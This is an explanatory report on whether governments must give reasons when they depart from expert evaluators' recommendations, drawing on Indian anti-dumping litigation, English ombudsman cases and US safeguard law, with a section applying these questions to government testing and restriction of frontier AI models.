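# Whether governments must justify departures from safety evaluators' recommendations

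## What does it mean for a government to depart from an evaluator's recommendation?

In August 2020, an Indian government investigator found that exporters in China, Malaysia and Vietnam were selling the chemical choline chloride in India below its normal value. The investigator recommended a five-year anti-dumping duty, an extra import tax on underpriced foreign goods that injure domestic producers. That December, the finance ministry issued a one-sentence memorandum refusing to impose the duty, without giving reasons. An Indian producer appealed to the country's customs tribunal, which held in *Jubilant Ingrevia Limited vs Designated Authority* (Gupta, 2021) that the ministry could refuse, but only if it gave reasons in its decision.

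In many governments, an expert body (the evaluator) investigates or tests something and reports on it. A minister, president, department or agency (the decision-maker) has the legal power to act on the report and can often choose not to. A decision that is stricter or more lenient than the evaluator recommended is a departure. Courts and legislatures have had to decide when a decision-maker must give reasons for a departure and who may challenge the decision. Trade regulation has produced the most developed answers. The same questions now arise for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because several governments have set up institutes to test them and the United States has blocked some models.

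The evaluator can be part of the government. India's trade investigator works within the commerce ministry, and the Delhi High Court, in a passage that Gupta quoted, treated it as part of the central government rather than a distinct third party. In the United States, the main government tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The same department formally decided to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. When the evaluator and decision-maker are this closely connected, outsiders can see a departure only if the evaluator puts its view in writing before the decision. Otherwise the evaluator can adjust its report in advance to fit the decision, leaving no record of disagreement. Critics raised a similar worry about CAISI in AP's *Staff at the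 US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

### Findings and recommendations

A decision-maker can accept all of an evaluator's findings about the facts and still reject its recommendation about what to do. In the choline chloride case, the investigator found that the exporters had dumped the goods, that the domestic industry had suffered material injury, and that the dumping had caused the injury. Under a separate heading, it recommended a duty equal to the margin of dumping or the margin of injury, whichever was smaller.

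English courts give findings more legal weight than recommendations. Basildon council published the names, ages and medical details of Traveller children in the papers for a planning meeting and on its website. The Local Government Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against English councils, found maladministration and injustice, and recommended an apology and £300 for each of the two women who complained. The council apologised but would not pay. In *Gallagher & Anor, R (on the application of) v Basildon District Council*, Parker (2010) ruled that the ombudsman's findings bound the council unless a court quashed them, but that the council could lawfully reject the recommended payment if it did so rationally.

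His explanation for the difference applies well beyond local government. Findings rest on an independent investigation, or on an expert assessment that the ombudsman is unusually well placed to make. Reasonable people have more room to disagree about the remedy, since there may be several options, each drawing on a limited budget for which councillors answer to voters. The British government relied on the same distinction more recently when it accepted an ombudsman's finding of maladministration in how officials had told women born in the 1950s about changes to their state pension age, but refused compensation. The Work and Pensions Committee's *Correspondence with the Secretary of State, relating to the Government's revised decision* (2026) challenges that position.

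### Four arrangements

How much a recommendation constrains the decision-maker depends on what the law attaches to it. Four arrangements, from weakest to strongest, cover most cases.

| Arrangement | What the decision-maker must do to depart | What happens if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that the decision-maker may ignore | Nothing | The advice has no effect |
| Comply or explain | Give reasons for the departure | It breaches the rule, having neither complied nor explained |
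| A recommendation that takes effect unless the decision-maker overrides it | Take a positive decision to override, usually by a deadline | The recommendation becomes the decision |
| A binding determination | It cannot depart; it can only ask a court to quash the determination | The determination stands |

CAISI's work on AI models belongs in the top row because, as Transformer reported, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Such advice can still influence decisions. Parker noted that councils once rejected nearly 10 percent of the ombudsman's reports, and that the rate had since fallen to about 0.6 percent even though Parliament never made the recommendations binding. He thought court rulings on the status of the reports might have contributed.

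The findings of Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates central government, are subject to something close to a comply-or-explain rule. In *Bradley*, a 2008 case, the Court of Appeal held that a minister could reject such findings only for "cogent reasons", and a later court took this to require more than a preference for the minister's own view. Ministers do much of the explaining outside court. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*, a minister who refuses a remedy that the ombudsman recommended has to justify the refusal "in the parliamentary arena".

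Under an override rule, a recommendation takes effect unless the government acts to reject it. India has the opposite default for import duties, where a recommended duty comes into force only if the government issues a notification within three months. *Apcotex Industries Limited vs Designated Authority* (Gupta, 2022) dealt with 25 appeals together, and in 12 of them the ministry had let the three months run out without issuing a decision. Under an override rule, the same inaction would have brought those duties into force.

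Whether a government may depart from an evaluator's recommendation can depend on what the evaluator recommends. The Delhi High Court has held that when India's trade investigator finds against an import duty, the government cannot impose one. When the investigator recommends a duty, the government can decide whether to impose it. Under Indian law, the government can therefore depart from a recommendation only by declining to impose a duty.

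The ranking in the table measures how hard it is to depart from a recommendation, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone learns from a departure. A minister with a power to override might use it without explaining why, while a minister under a comply-or-explain rule can depart as often as she likes but must explain each departure.

### Five duties that are easy to confuse

People who demand that a government "answer" its experts tend to conflate five separate obligations: to consider the advice, to record reasons for departing from it, to publish those reasons, to hear the people affected before deciding, and to submit the decision to review. A legal system can impose some of these without the others.

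A duty to consider a recommendation does not always include a duty to publish reasons for rejecting it. In England, for example, a council must consider the further report that the local ombudsman issues when the council has not put matters right. If the council still refuses, the ombudsman can make it print a statement in local publications, but the statement has to include the council's reasons only if the council wants them there. Residents may therefore never find out what the council's consideration involved.

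A government can also record its reasons without publishing them. In a commentary on the choline chloride ruling, the Indian law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan wrote that the finance ministry was understood to keep its reasons for refusing duties in internal files. These reportedly included the interests of industries that use the imported goods, but the ministry's memoranda left them out. A private record is of little use to a company that wants to know why it lost, but it does have some value. India's Supreme Court has reasoned that having to write reasons down makes officials consider the matter properly, makes the decision clearer and lowers the chance of an arbitrary one. It therefore applied the duty even to quasi-judicial decisions (those that settle a dispute between parties, much as a court would) that cannot be appealed. A judge or an auditor with the right to see the file can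 also read the reasons, which matters when the evidence is too sensitive to publish.

Courts and tribunals have differed on whether a government must hear from affected people before departing from a recommendation. An English developer, Nestwood Homes, complained that its council had given it no chance to make representations before deciding how to respond to the ombudsman's recommended remedy. The judge rejected the challenge, as the Local Government Lawyer headline *Court backs decision to pay only 20% of £250k recommended by LGO* indicates. According to a company's later submission to India's customs tribunal, CESTAT, the tribunal's *Apcotex* ruling required the government to record and convey its tentative reasons before rejecting a recommendation.

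Judicial review depends heavily on the duty to give reasons, as the Basildon case suggests. In September 2008, a council committee considered the ombudsman's report and refused to pay, without giving reasons. After the two women sued, the council reconsidered and this time explained that a payment would not undo the worry, that it had corrected its mistake immediately, and that the consequences the families feared had not happened. The judge could then test those reasons. He found that the council had missed the point of the payment, which the ombudsman had recommended precisely because nothing could restore the families to their earlier position, and that it had not addressed whether £300 was a reasonable sum. He quashed the refusal. He also said that a court may look carefully at a council's reasons "if" it provides them, so where the law provides for review but does not require reasons,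 a cautious official may decide it is safer not to give any.

### Review, appeal, remand and standing

Judicial review checks whether a decision was lawful. The court asks whether the decision-maker stayed within its powers, considered what it should have, ignored what it should have ignored, and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. The court does not ask what the best decision would have been, but a tribunal hearing a merits appeal can, and it may replace the original decision with its own.

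A court or tribunal that finds a fault but does not want to decide the matter itself can order a remand, which sends the decision back to the decision-maker to take again. The choline chloride producer had asked the tribunal to order the government to impose the duty, but Gupta set the memorandum aside and sent the recommendation back for a fresh decision. The Basildon women also won without an order for payment. One of the judges in *Bradley* said that a successful judicial review only requires the minister to "think again". The government may then reach the same answer with better reasons, so anyone proposing a duty to explain should expect it to change some outcomes and only improve the recorded reasons for others.

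Standing is a particular person's or body's legal right to bring the challenge. In both cases the challengers were the people the recommendation would have benefited, which seems natural. Deciding who has standing is harder when nobody can say in advance who would benefit.

### Two directions of departure for an AI model

A government can depart from an evaluator's advice on an AI model by allowing a release that the evaluator warned against or by restricting a model that the evaluator cleared, and different people bear the losses in each case.

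If an evaluator warns that a model would give substantial help to people attacking computer networks and the government permits its release anyway, the developer has nothing to complain about. The people who stand to lose are future victims of attacks, who do not yet know they will be victims and may never be able to trace an attack to the model. If the evaluator sees no reason to hold the model back and the government blocks it, the developer immediately loses revenue and its customers lose a product they were using or planning to use. In June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 altogether, which gave the company and its foreign customers an obvious grievance. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, pointed out that a Chinese competitor, Z.ai, released its own model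 a day after the restriction, and argued that such limits make openly available models more attractive.

Trade disputes are more evenly matched. Domestic producers lose when a duty is refused, importers and the industries that buy from them lose when it is imposed, and both sides tend to be identifiable businesses that can afford lawyers. If AI law borrowed the usual rule that challengers must show some loss of their own, most challenges would probably come from developers contesting restrictions. Lawsuits would then push governments toward release. To correct that, the law would have to give standing to someone who can represent the many people a release might harm, such as a public-interest body or the evaluator itself.

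### Test results without recommendations

All of this assumes that the evaluator has made a recommendation, which is mostly not the case for frontier models. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), housed in the standards agency NIST. NIST's official description of its work, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not list advising on whether a model should go on sale. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before deployment.

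The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is in a similar position. It is not a regulator, and techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, reported that the institute intended its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

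CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI judged it probably the most capable model of its kind at release, rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed. Officials could accept the whole assessment and still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

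Under India's trade regulations, an investigator that finds dumping, injury and a causal link must recommend an amount of duty that would remove the injury. CAISSI's published task list has no comparable rule connecting a measured capability to a decision on release. A government that allows a model's release after worrying test results may have acted unwisely, but it has not departed from a recommendation, so a duty to explain departures would not apply.

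Legislators could ask evaluators to make recommendations, or they could attach the duty to findings, much as English law does for the Parliamentary Ombudsman. Under a findings-based duty, a government would need cogent reasons to dispute a measured capability, but it would owe no explanation if it accepted the measurement and released the model anyway, as ministers did with the pension finding. Requiring recommendations would close that gap, but testers would then have to give a judgement that the British institute has so far declined to give. This is harder for clearances than for warnings, because a test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to elicit the capability.

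## Must India's finance ministry give reasons for refusing a recommended anti-dumping duty?

India's customs tribunal, CESTAT, has held since October 2021 that the finance ministry must give reasons when it refuses a recommended duty. The government challenged the tribunal's rulings in the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court, but neither court settled whether the tribunal was right. In 2023 Parliament passed an amendment intended to stop companies from appealing to the tribunal against the ministry's decisions. Three years later, lawyers were still arguing about whether that amendment had come into force.

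### From investigation to duty

The Directorate General of Trade Remedies (DGTR), part of the commerce ministry, investigates whether exporters are dumping goods in India and whether this harms Indian producers. The finance ministry then decides whether to impose a duty. The Customs Tariff Act 1975 authorises the duty, and rules from 1995 set out the procedure. The rules call the official in charge of the investigation the "designated authority".

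The rules, which Gupta set out in the choline chloride ruling, give outsiders a large part in the first stage. Domestic producers apply in writing, and the DGTR announces the investigation and notifies the known exporters and their governments. It must let industries that use the goods submit information, and consumer organisations too if shops commonly sell the product. Each side can see the other's evidence. The DGTR compares the export price with the normal value and examines whether the imports have caused or threatened material injury. It discloses the essential facts to the parties for comment before it reaches a conclusion, which Rule 17 gives it one year to do. If it finds dumping and injury, its published findings must include the facts, the law and the reasons that led to the conclusion.

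In the second, much shorter stage, the government "may" impose a duty under section 9A of the Act. The duty can be no higher than the margin of dumping, which is the gap between the normal value and the export price. Rule 18 gives the government three months from the publication of the findings to impose it by notification in the Official Gazette. The duty lapses after five years, but the government can extend it for up to five more if a "sunset review" by the DGTR shows that dumping and injury would probably continue or return. The passages of section 9A and rule 18 on imposing a duty do not mention hearings or reasons for refusing a duty.

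The version of Section 9C that Gupta quoted allowed a company to appeal to the tribunal against an "order of determination" regarding the existence, degree and effect of dumping. Much of the litigation since 2021 has been about whether a finance ministry refusal to impose a duty counts as such an order.

### Why the tribunal required reasons

The DGTR published its findings on choline chloride on 25 August 2020, and the finance ministry refused the recommended duty on 14 December. Jubilant Ingrevia, the Indian producer, appealed. The government argued that the Act gave no right of appeal against a refusal, that the ministry had discretion, that a recommendation created no rights, and that the public interest could justify refusing a duty. Gupta, the tribunal's president, sat with two other members and ruled on 27 October 2021. He agreed that the ministry had discretion and could consider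 the public interest, but he held that Jubilant could appeal and that the ministry should have given reasons for its refusal.

On the right of appeal, Gupta relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Saurashtra Chemicals* (2000), where a company had tried to appeal against the investigator's recommendation. The Court said that the recommendation was only advice and that the right of appeal was against the "determination", which the central government had yet to make. He reasoned that if the government makes a determination when it imposes a duty, it also makes one when it refuses.

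Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan questioned this step. The DGTR had already determined that dumping existed and how much harm it did, so it was unclear what was left for the finance ministry to determine. A ministry that refuses a duty to keep prices down for Indian manufacturers has not decided whether foreign companies dumped their goods.

The objection is strong against the wording Gupta quoted, but he appears to have quoted an old version of the section. According to the annotated statute published by Tax Management India, Parliament replaced that wording from 1 August 2019, more than a year before the ministry refused the choline chloride duty. The new wording, which the Delhi High Court later reproduced in an order extracted by TaxTMI (2025), referred only to "the order of determination or review thereof". Removing the reference to the existence, degree and effect of dumping would have made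 Gupta's conclusion somewhat easier to defend.

His argument for requiring reasons depended on the decision being quasi-judicial. The Supreme Court had said in *Reliance Industries* (2006) that an anti-dumping case settles a dispute between domestic producers and importers. Under other decisions of the Court, an authority that settles disputes must record its reasons. These need not be as elaborate as a court's judgment, but they must be clear enough to show that the authority considered the points in dispute. The Court has also warned against "rubber-stamp reasons", meaning wording that only appears to explain the decision.

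Gupta added that the ministry had more to explain because the DGTR had already carried out the detailed analysis of many factors that the Act and the rules prescribe. If the ministry disagreed, it had to address those findings. He did not impose the same burden on a ministry that accepts a recommendation. Reasons from the ministry are less necessary in that case, because the DGTR's findings already contain reasons that the affected companies can read and challenge.

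At the hearing, the government's representatives argued that public interest justified refusing the duty. Gupta would not consider the argument because the memorandum had not mentioned public interest. If a ministry could give its reasons for the first time in court, it would have little incentive to work them out when making the decision.

### The case for treating the duty as legislation

The government's strongest reply is that an anti-dumping duty is a tax. India's constitution allows taxes only by authority of law, and Parliament has delegated the power to impose this one to the government. On that view, officials make law when they issue a duty notification, so declining to issue one leaves the law unchanged. A legislature does not owe each affected company a hearing or a reasoned decision when it leaves a tax rate as it is.

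The argument has support from the Supreme Court, where a three-judge bench held in *Haridas Exports* (2002) that imposing or not imposing an anti-dumping duty is a legislative act. As Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan pointed out, the Rajasthan High Court took the same view in 2005. *Jindal Poly Film*, a judgment that Gupta quoted in Jubilant's favour, also partly helps the government. The Delhi High Court allowed an appeal against a finding that no duty was needed, but it described the gazette notification that imposes a duty as "an act of delegated legislation". Gupta used the case to show that the right of appeal should be read broadly and did not address this description.

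The tribunal's position is also somewhat circular. In *Reliance Industries*, the Supreme Court called the process quasi-judicial partly because companies could appeal against the result. In the choline chloride case, Gupta required reasons partly because Jubilant could appeal. Both grounds become weaker if Parliament removes the right to appeal. The duty to give reasons might still survive, because the Supreme Court has said that quasi-judicial authorities must record reasons whether or not anyone can appeal.

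As a fallback, Gupta cited *Shri Sitaram Sugar*, in which the Supreme Court said that arbitrary action, even legislative action, violates the constitutional guarantee of equality. This would let a court strike down an irrational refusal, but it does not clearly oblige the government to give written reasons. The main authority he cited for that obligation concerns quasi-judicial decisions, so it still matters whether a refusal is classified as legislative or quasi-judicial.

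Neither label fits the ministry's decision perfectly, because the decision can involve two questions. One is whether particular exporters sold choline chloride below its normal value, which is a factual dispute between identifiable companies, much like a court case. The other is whether Indian feed makers or steel users should pay more to protect a domestic supplier, which is closer to ordinary tax policy. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan understood the ministry's refusals to rest partly on the interests of user industries, which supports the government's classification. But if the ministry gives no reasons, nobody outside it can tell whether it rejected the DGTR's factual findings or accepted them and made a policy choice. That is a good argument for requiring at least a short explanation under either label.

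### What the tribunal added in later cases

In the choline chloride case, Jubilant complained that the ministry had neither heard it nor given reasons. Gupta decided the case on the lack of reasons and did not order a hearing. The tribunal went further on 30 August 2022, in the appeals led by Apcotex, a rubber producer. J.K. Paper later argued before CESTAT that this ruling required the government to send out tentative reasons first, so that the domestic industry could respond before the decision became final.

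Tentative reasons let a company correct a mistake before the ministry makes its final decision, for example by showing that the users the ministry wants to protect have other suppliers. Reasons published with the final decision help the company decide whether to appeal. Giving tentative reasons also adds another round of submissions to a process with a three-month limit.

The steel industry's case shows how specific those submissions could be. In October 2021 the DGTR recommended extending the duty on Chinese wire rod for five years. *Indian Steel Association vs Designated Authority* (Gupta, 2022) recounts that the DGTR had found that Chinese producers had large surplus capacity and were selling to other countries at dumped prices. It also noted that the European Commission had just continued its own duty on Chinese wire rod. Considering Indian users, the DGTR found enough domestic competition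 to prevent a monopoly, and it proposed a duty based on a reference price so that importers would not be penalised for buying at fair prices.

The finance ministry refused the duty on 7 February 2022, a little over three months after the choline chloride ruling. Its memorandum was longer than the one Jubilant had received. It cited the ministry's legal powers and recorded that the government had considered the findings, but still gave no reason for rejecting them. Before the tribunal, the government argued that the association could not appeal and that a legislative decision required neither a hearing nor reasons. The association also brought a second appeal, and the tribunal decided both appeals on 20 December 2022. According to Gupta (2022), in *Indian Steel Association vs Designated Authority*, the second appeal arose from a customs notification of 13 January 2022 rather than a memorandum.

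The ministry has given a general reason for at least one refusal. When it rejected a duty on caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, it said it was acting in the public interest. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan doubted whether that statement alone would satisfy a court. The statement probably would not meet the standard that Gupta applied in the choline chloride case, because it does not identify whose interests the ministry considered or which of the DGTR's findings it disputed.

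The ministry also often missed the three-month limit. The dates below come from the tribunal's rulings and later court records. The rulings include one on an appeal by the Plastics Machinery Manufacturers Association of India, which the tribunal decided on the same day as J.K. Paper's (Gupta, 2023).

| Appellant | DGTR findings | Ministry's refusal | Timing against the three-month limit | Tribunal ruling |
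|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jubilant Ingrevia | 25 August 2020 | 14 December 2020 | 19 days late | 27 October 2021 |
| Apcotex | 12 May 2021 | 20 July 2021 | In time | 30 August 2022 |
| Indian Steel Association (wire rod) | 28 October 2021 | 7 February 2022 | 10 days late | 20 December 2022 |
| J.K. Paper | 26 November 2021 | 3 March 2022 | 5 days late | 18 January 2023 |
| Plastics machinery makers | 16 February 2022 | 26 May 2022 | 10 days late | 18 January 2023 |
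| Reliance Industries | 29 July 2022 | 28 October 2022 | In time | 23 December 2022 |

The late refusals probably made no legal difference. Rule 18 sets a deadline for imposing a duty but none for refusing one, so the government had already let the recommendation lapse when it sent those four memoranda. Such a deadline puts pressure only on a ministry that wants to follow the advice.

These cases do not show how often the ministry refuses recommendations. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan wrote after the choline chloride ruling that the ministry had rejected "several" in the previous two years. The 25 appeals in the *Apcotex* group suggest that refusals and missed deadlines were common by 2022. But calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of accepted recommendations and the number of refusals that nobody appealed.

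### What happened to the remands

Section 9C allows the tribunal to confirm, modify or annul a decision that a company appeals. As written, this is close to a merits appeal, but the tribunal used the power more like a court conducting judicial review. In the choline chloride case, it sent the decision back instead of ordering the duty. It held that the original three-month limit did not apply to the new decision, and it set no other deadline.

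By the end of 2022 the tribunal was issuing stricter orders. Reliance Industries had benefited from a duty on styrene butadiene rubber since 2017, and the ministry refused to extend it. *Rishiroop Limited versus Union of India & Anr* (Singh, 2025) records that the tribunal set aside the refusal and gave the government three months to decide again. In the meantime, customs officers were to assess imports of the rubber provisionally, which lets importers bring in their goods but leaves the final tax bill open in case the government later imposes the duty.

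The tribunal had taken this measure from the Delhi High Court, where the government was already challenging the choline chloride ruling. In September 2022, a little over ten months after the tribunal's remand, the High Court ordered provisional assessment of choline chloride imports so that importers would know they might have to pay. It added that the order gave Jubilant no advantage in the main case. Neither that order nor the High Court's later judgment closing the case mentions a new ministry decision on choline chloride.

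The government also took the plastics machinery case to the Supreme Court. On 9 December 2024, the government's lawyer told the court that the producers had given up both the recommended duty and their claims under the tribunal's order. The court dismissed the petition because there was nothing left to decide, so it did not rule on whether producers can appeal or whether the ministry owes them reasons.

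The Delhi High Court did the same on 13 February 2025 with 24 government petitions, including those against Jubilant and Apcotex. The petitions, listed in *Union Of India vs M/S Gujrat State Fertilizers* (2025), concerned products including acrylic fibre, melamine, caprolactam, glass fibre and stainless steel. In every case the government had challenged a tribunal ruling that set aside its refusal of a duty, and the producer no longer wanted to pursue the duty. According to TPM Consultants' *Petitions Filed Before the High Court Challenging Orders of the CESTAT*, the producers had written to the finance ministry to withdraw their rights. The court expressly left the legal questions open for another case. It did so again six weeks later in the Reliance case, where it also ordered the release of any bonds that companies had given as security for the possible duty.

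The court orders do not explain why so many producers gave up, but a related case suggests one reason. Gujarat Fluorochemicals had benefited for most of the period since 2005 from a duty on Chinese polytetrafluoroethylene, the plastic best known as Teflon. When the ministry refused to extend the duty in July 2022, the company challenged the refusal directly in the Delhi High Court. In *M/S Gujarat Fluorochemicals Limited vs Union Of India & Anr* (Singh, 2025), the court allowed the company to withdraw in March 2025 because the DGTR had begun a new investigation at the company's request. A new recommendation based on current prices may well be more useful to a producer than the right to have an old one reconsidered, especially after a long case. Jubilant's case ended four and a half years after the DGTR had recommended a five-year duty.

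The requirement to give reasons therefore had little practical effect for the producers involved in the 24 Delhi petitions. They won remands at the tribunal, but the government chose to litigate. In most cases the producers waited more than two years, and they ended up without the anti-dumping duties they wanted. These cases do not show whether the requirement would help if enforced, because the ministry never had to comply with a final ruling that it give reasons.

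### Parliament's response

The government also tried to change the law. Section 134 of the *Finance Act of 2023*, published in The Gazette of India (2023), amended the appeal provision with effect from 1 January 1995. TaxGuru reported that the stated aim was to "remove ambiguity" about what companies could appeal against. While the bill was before Parliament, the law firm Economic Laws Practice wrote in *Budget Buzz Customs Tariff Act* (2023) that the government had made the change retrospective to negate the issue pending in the courts.

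Under the amendment, section 9C no longer refers to an "order of determination", only to a "determination or review". A new explanation defines these as determinations or reviews carried out in the manner specified in the trade rules. Under rule 17, the designated authority determines whether dumping has occurred, so the finance ministry's decision to accept or refuse the recommendation falls outside the definition and cannot be appealed under section 9C. The explanation also covers the rules on safeguards and subsidies.

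A matching change affects the ministry's role. The Act had provided that the government would have the amount of a foreign subsidy "ascertained and determined". Section 134, as published by Tax Management India in *Amendment of sections 9, 9A and 9C* (2023), removes the words "and determined". If the ministry does not determine anything, it is harder to describe its decision as a determination that a company can appeal.

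As a result, an importer that has to pay a duty can still appeal against the DGTR findings behind it. But a producer that obtained favourable findings and was then refused a duty by the finance ministry has nothing useful to appeal against, because it agrees with the findings. The tribunal could no longer review the ministry's decision to depart from them.

The change also conflicts with *Saurashtra Chemicals*, as Parthasarathy (2023) observed in *Implications of Proposed Amendments to Customs Tariff Act*. In that case, the Supreme Court said that the central government makes the determination and that the DGTR's role is purely advisory. Parliament can change a statute after a court has interpreted it, so the conflict does not make the amendment invalid, but it leaves lower courts with an awkward precedent. Pathak and Gour (2024), in *Navigating the Aftermath*, called the result a "jurisdictional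 face-off" between the tribunal and the government.

Commentators disagreed about whether the amendment also ended the duty to give reasons. According to *To impose (or not to impose) anti-dumping duty*, a commentary reposted by CAalley, the amendment means that the government need not explain why it accepts or rejects a recommendation. Parthasarathy thought the question remained open. His view is better, because removing an appeal to one tribunal is different from removing the obligation that the tribunal enforced. Producers can still petition a High Court, as Gujarat Fluorochemicals did, but they would first have to persuade it that the decision is quasi-judicial.

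### Is the amendment in force?

In August 2025 the tribunal had to apply the amendment in a dispute over spectacle lenses. The DGTR had recommended a duty on semi-finished lenses from China in September 2022, and the finance ministry imposed it that December. A company appealed against the duty, and the government replied that the 2023 amendment had removed the tribunal's power to hear a challenge to the ministry's notification.

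According to JurisHour's *Anti-Dumping Appeals Not Maintainable Against Finance Ministry Notifications Post 2023 Amendment*, a tribunal bench that again included Gupta agreed with the government that the amendment, once in force, would let companies appeal only against the designated authority's determination. But the bench held that the amendment was not in force, because the government had never issued the required notification.

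That conclusion rests on a technical argument about the Finance Act. Taxscan's *Appeal Maintainable Against Anti-Dumping Duty on Ophthalmic Lenses* reports that the company's lawyer argued the Act required a separate notification for this group of provisions. He pointed out that similar provisions in the 2021 and 2022 Finance Acts had taken effect only after notifications. The government replied that section 134 needed no notification because it specifies its own starting date, 1 January 1995. The Act's general rule on commencement allows exceptions elsewhere in the Act, which helps the government. The company could answer that the government had issued notifications for neighbouring provisions on indirect tax but not for this one.

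The government challenged the ruling in the Delhi High Court. The judges were concerned that the tribunal's view "could have unintended consequences" and agreed to examine the question (Dhyani, *Does CESTAT Have Jurisdiction To Hear Challenge To Central Govt Notifications*, 2025). According to extracts published by TaxTMI, they suspended the ruling in the meantime and allowed the tribunal to continue hearing appeals only so far as they concerned the DGTR's findings. The case was still pending in April 2026 (Bhatt & Joshi Associates, *Anti-Dumping Duty in India*, 2026).

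The tribunal continued to decide appeals within those limits. GKB Ophthalmics had appealed against the DGTR's findings in a case about lenses. On 27 April 2026, the tribunal sent the case back to the DGTR to recalculate the price at which imports would stop injuring Indian producers, according to TPM Consultants' *From the Court Room* (2026).

Producers whose recommended duties have stalled have turned to the High Courts instead. Owens-Corning's Indian company and others petitioned the Bombay High Court, complaining that the government had not acted on the DGTR's recommendation of 8 September 2025. They asked for provisional assessment of imports in the meantime. TaxGuru's *Owens-Corning (India) Private Limited & Ors. Vs Union of India* reports that the court ordered the government to reply and scheduled the case for 3 August 2026. The producers also cited similar petitions pending in Delhi,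 Gujarat and Madras.

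## How do the United States, Britain and the European Union handle rejected trade recommendations?

In the United States and Britain, the government explains its rejection of a trade recommendation mainly to the legislature. A US president who departs from a recommended safeguard must send Congress detailed reasons, and a British minister who rejects a recommendation must make a statement to the House of Commons. A different US law lets the president cancel an import ban without giving anyone detailed reasons. In the European Union, the same body investigates and decides, so its general duty to give reasons covers the whole decision.

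A dispute like India's could not arise over US anti-dumping duties, because no US official has the discretion that India's finance ministry used. A duty follows if the Commerce Department finds dumping and the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent federal agency, finds that the imports have injured an American industry. However, the president has discretion over safeguards and over bans on imports that infringe patents.

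### US safeguards: reasons for Congress

A safeguard is a temporary limit or tax on imports that have surged and seriously injured a domestic industry, whether or not the prices were unfair. Under sections 201 to 204 of the Trade Act of 1974, an industry petitions the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigates and reports to the president. If the commission finds serious injury, the commissioners who voted for that finding recommend a remedy.

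*Action by President after determination of import injury*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the president to take "all appropriate and feasible action" that he determines will help the industry adjust and do more good than harm. He must consider the USITC's report, along with matters such as national security, the effect on consumers and the cost to taxpayers if he does nothing. A committee of government departments gives him a separate recommendation. He can raise duties, set quotas, pay for retraining, negotiate with exporting countries or combine these measures, or he can decide that no action is appropriate.

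On the day he acts, the president must send Congress a document with his reasons. If his action differs from the one the USITC recommended, he must "state in detail the reasons for the difference". He must also give detailed reasons if he takes no action. Like India's customs tribunal, Congress required more from a decision-maker who rejects the advice, since a president who follows the recommendation does not have to explain himself in the same detail.

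The duty applies whether the president gives the industry less protection than the USITC recommended or more. But he can act under this law only after the USITC finds serious injury or the threat of it. If the commissioners split equally, he may treat the result as such a finding. If a majority finds no injury, he has no safeguard power, much as India's government cannot impose an import duty that its investigator has advised against.

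In July 2026, President Trump gave American quartz slab manufacturers more protection than the USITC's commissioners had recommended. The Quartz Manufacturing Alliance of America, which represents makers of kitchen countertop slabs, had petitioned for a safeguard in September 2025. On 1 April 2026, the USITC found that rising imports were a substantial cause of serious injury or the threat of it. Two commissioners recommended a 25% tariff on imports within a quota and 40% on imports above it (Moroses, 2026, *ITC Recommends Trump Impose Tariffs On Quartz Surfaces*). The USITC's chair, Amy Karpel, also recommended exempting imports from Canada, Mexico and some other countries (USITC, 2026).

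The USITC reported to the president on 18 May. It also had to publish a summary, *Quartz Surface Products* (2026), so outsiders could compare the advice with the decision. The Office of the United States Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, had already announced a public hearing and invited producers, importers, exporters and "other interested parties" to submit evidence between the recommendation and the decision (USTR, 2026).

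On 31 July, Trump issued the proclamation *To Facilitate Positive Adjustment to Competition From Imports of Quartz Surface Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The law normally gives a president 60 days to act, or up to about 75 if he asks the USITC for more information, and Trump took 74. Law360's *Trump Orders Quartz Tariffs Following ITC Recommendation* reported that he raised the top rate to 50%. In Quartz Manufacturing Alliance of America's *President Trump's Bold Action Ensures Free and Fair Trade* (2026), the petitioners welcomed relief that "exceeds the relief recommended by the ITC" and gave the rates as 25% on imports up to 144 million square feet a year and 50% beyond that.

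The safeguard lasts four years from 15 August 2026, and each year the quota grows and the rates fall. Importers pay its tariffs on top of any other duties, according to Mondaq's *New Section 201 Safeguard Tariffs On Quartz Surface Products*. A quartz importer may therefore pay them in addition to an anti-dumping duty and a separate tariff on Chinese goods.

The extra ten percentage points need a good explanation. Trump chose the legal maximum for a new safeguard duty, which is 50 percentage points above the existing rate. The law also forbids a safeguard that goes beyond what is necessary to prevent or remedy the serious injury, so a useful explanation would show why 40% was too low. The president might think the commissioners misjudged how importers would respond, which would be a disagreement with their analysis, or he might accept their economics but put more weight on national security,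 which would be a policy choice.

The president sends the explanation to Congress. The same provision does not require the president to publish it or send it to the importers who will pay, and it gives them no right to reply. In practice, though, a document sent to Congress is hard to keep secret.

### Can Congress restore the recommendation?

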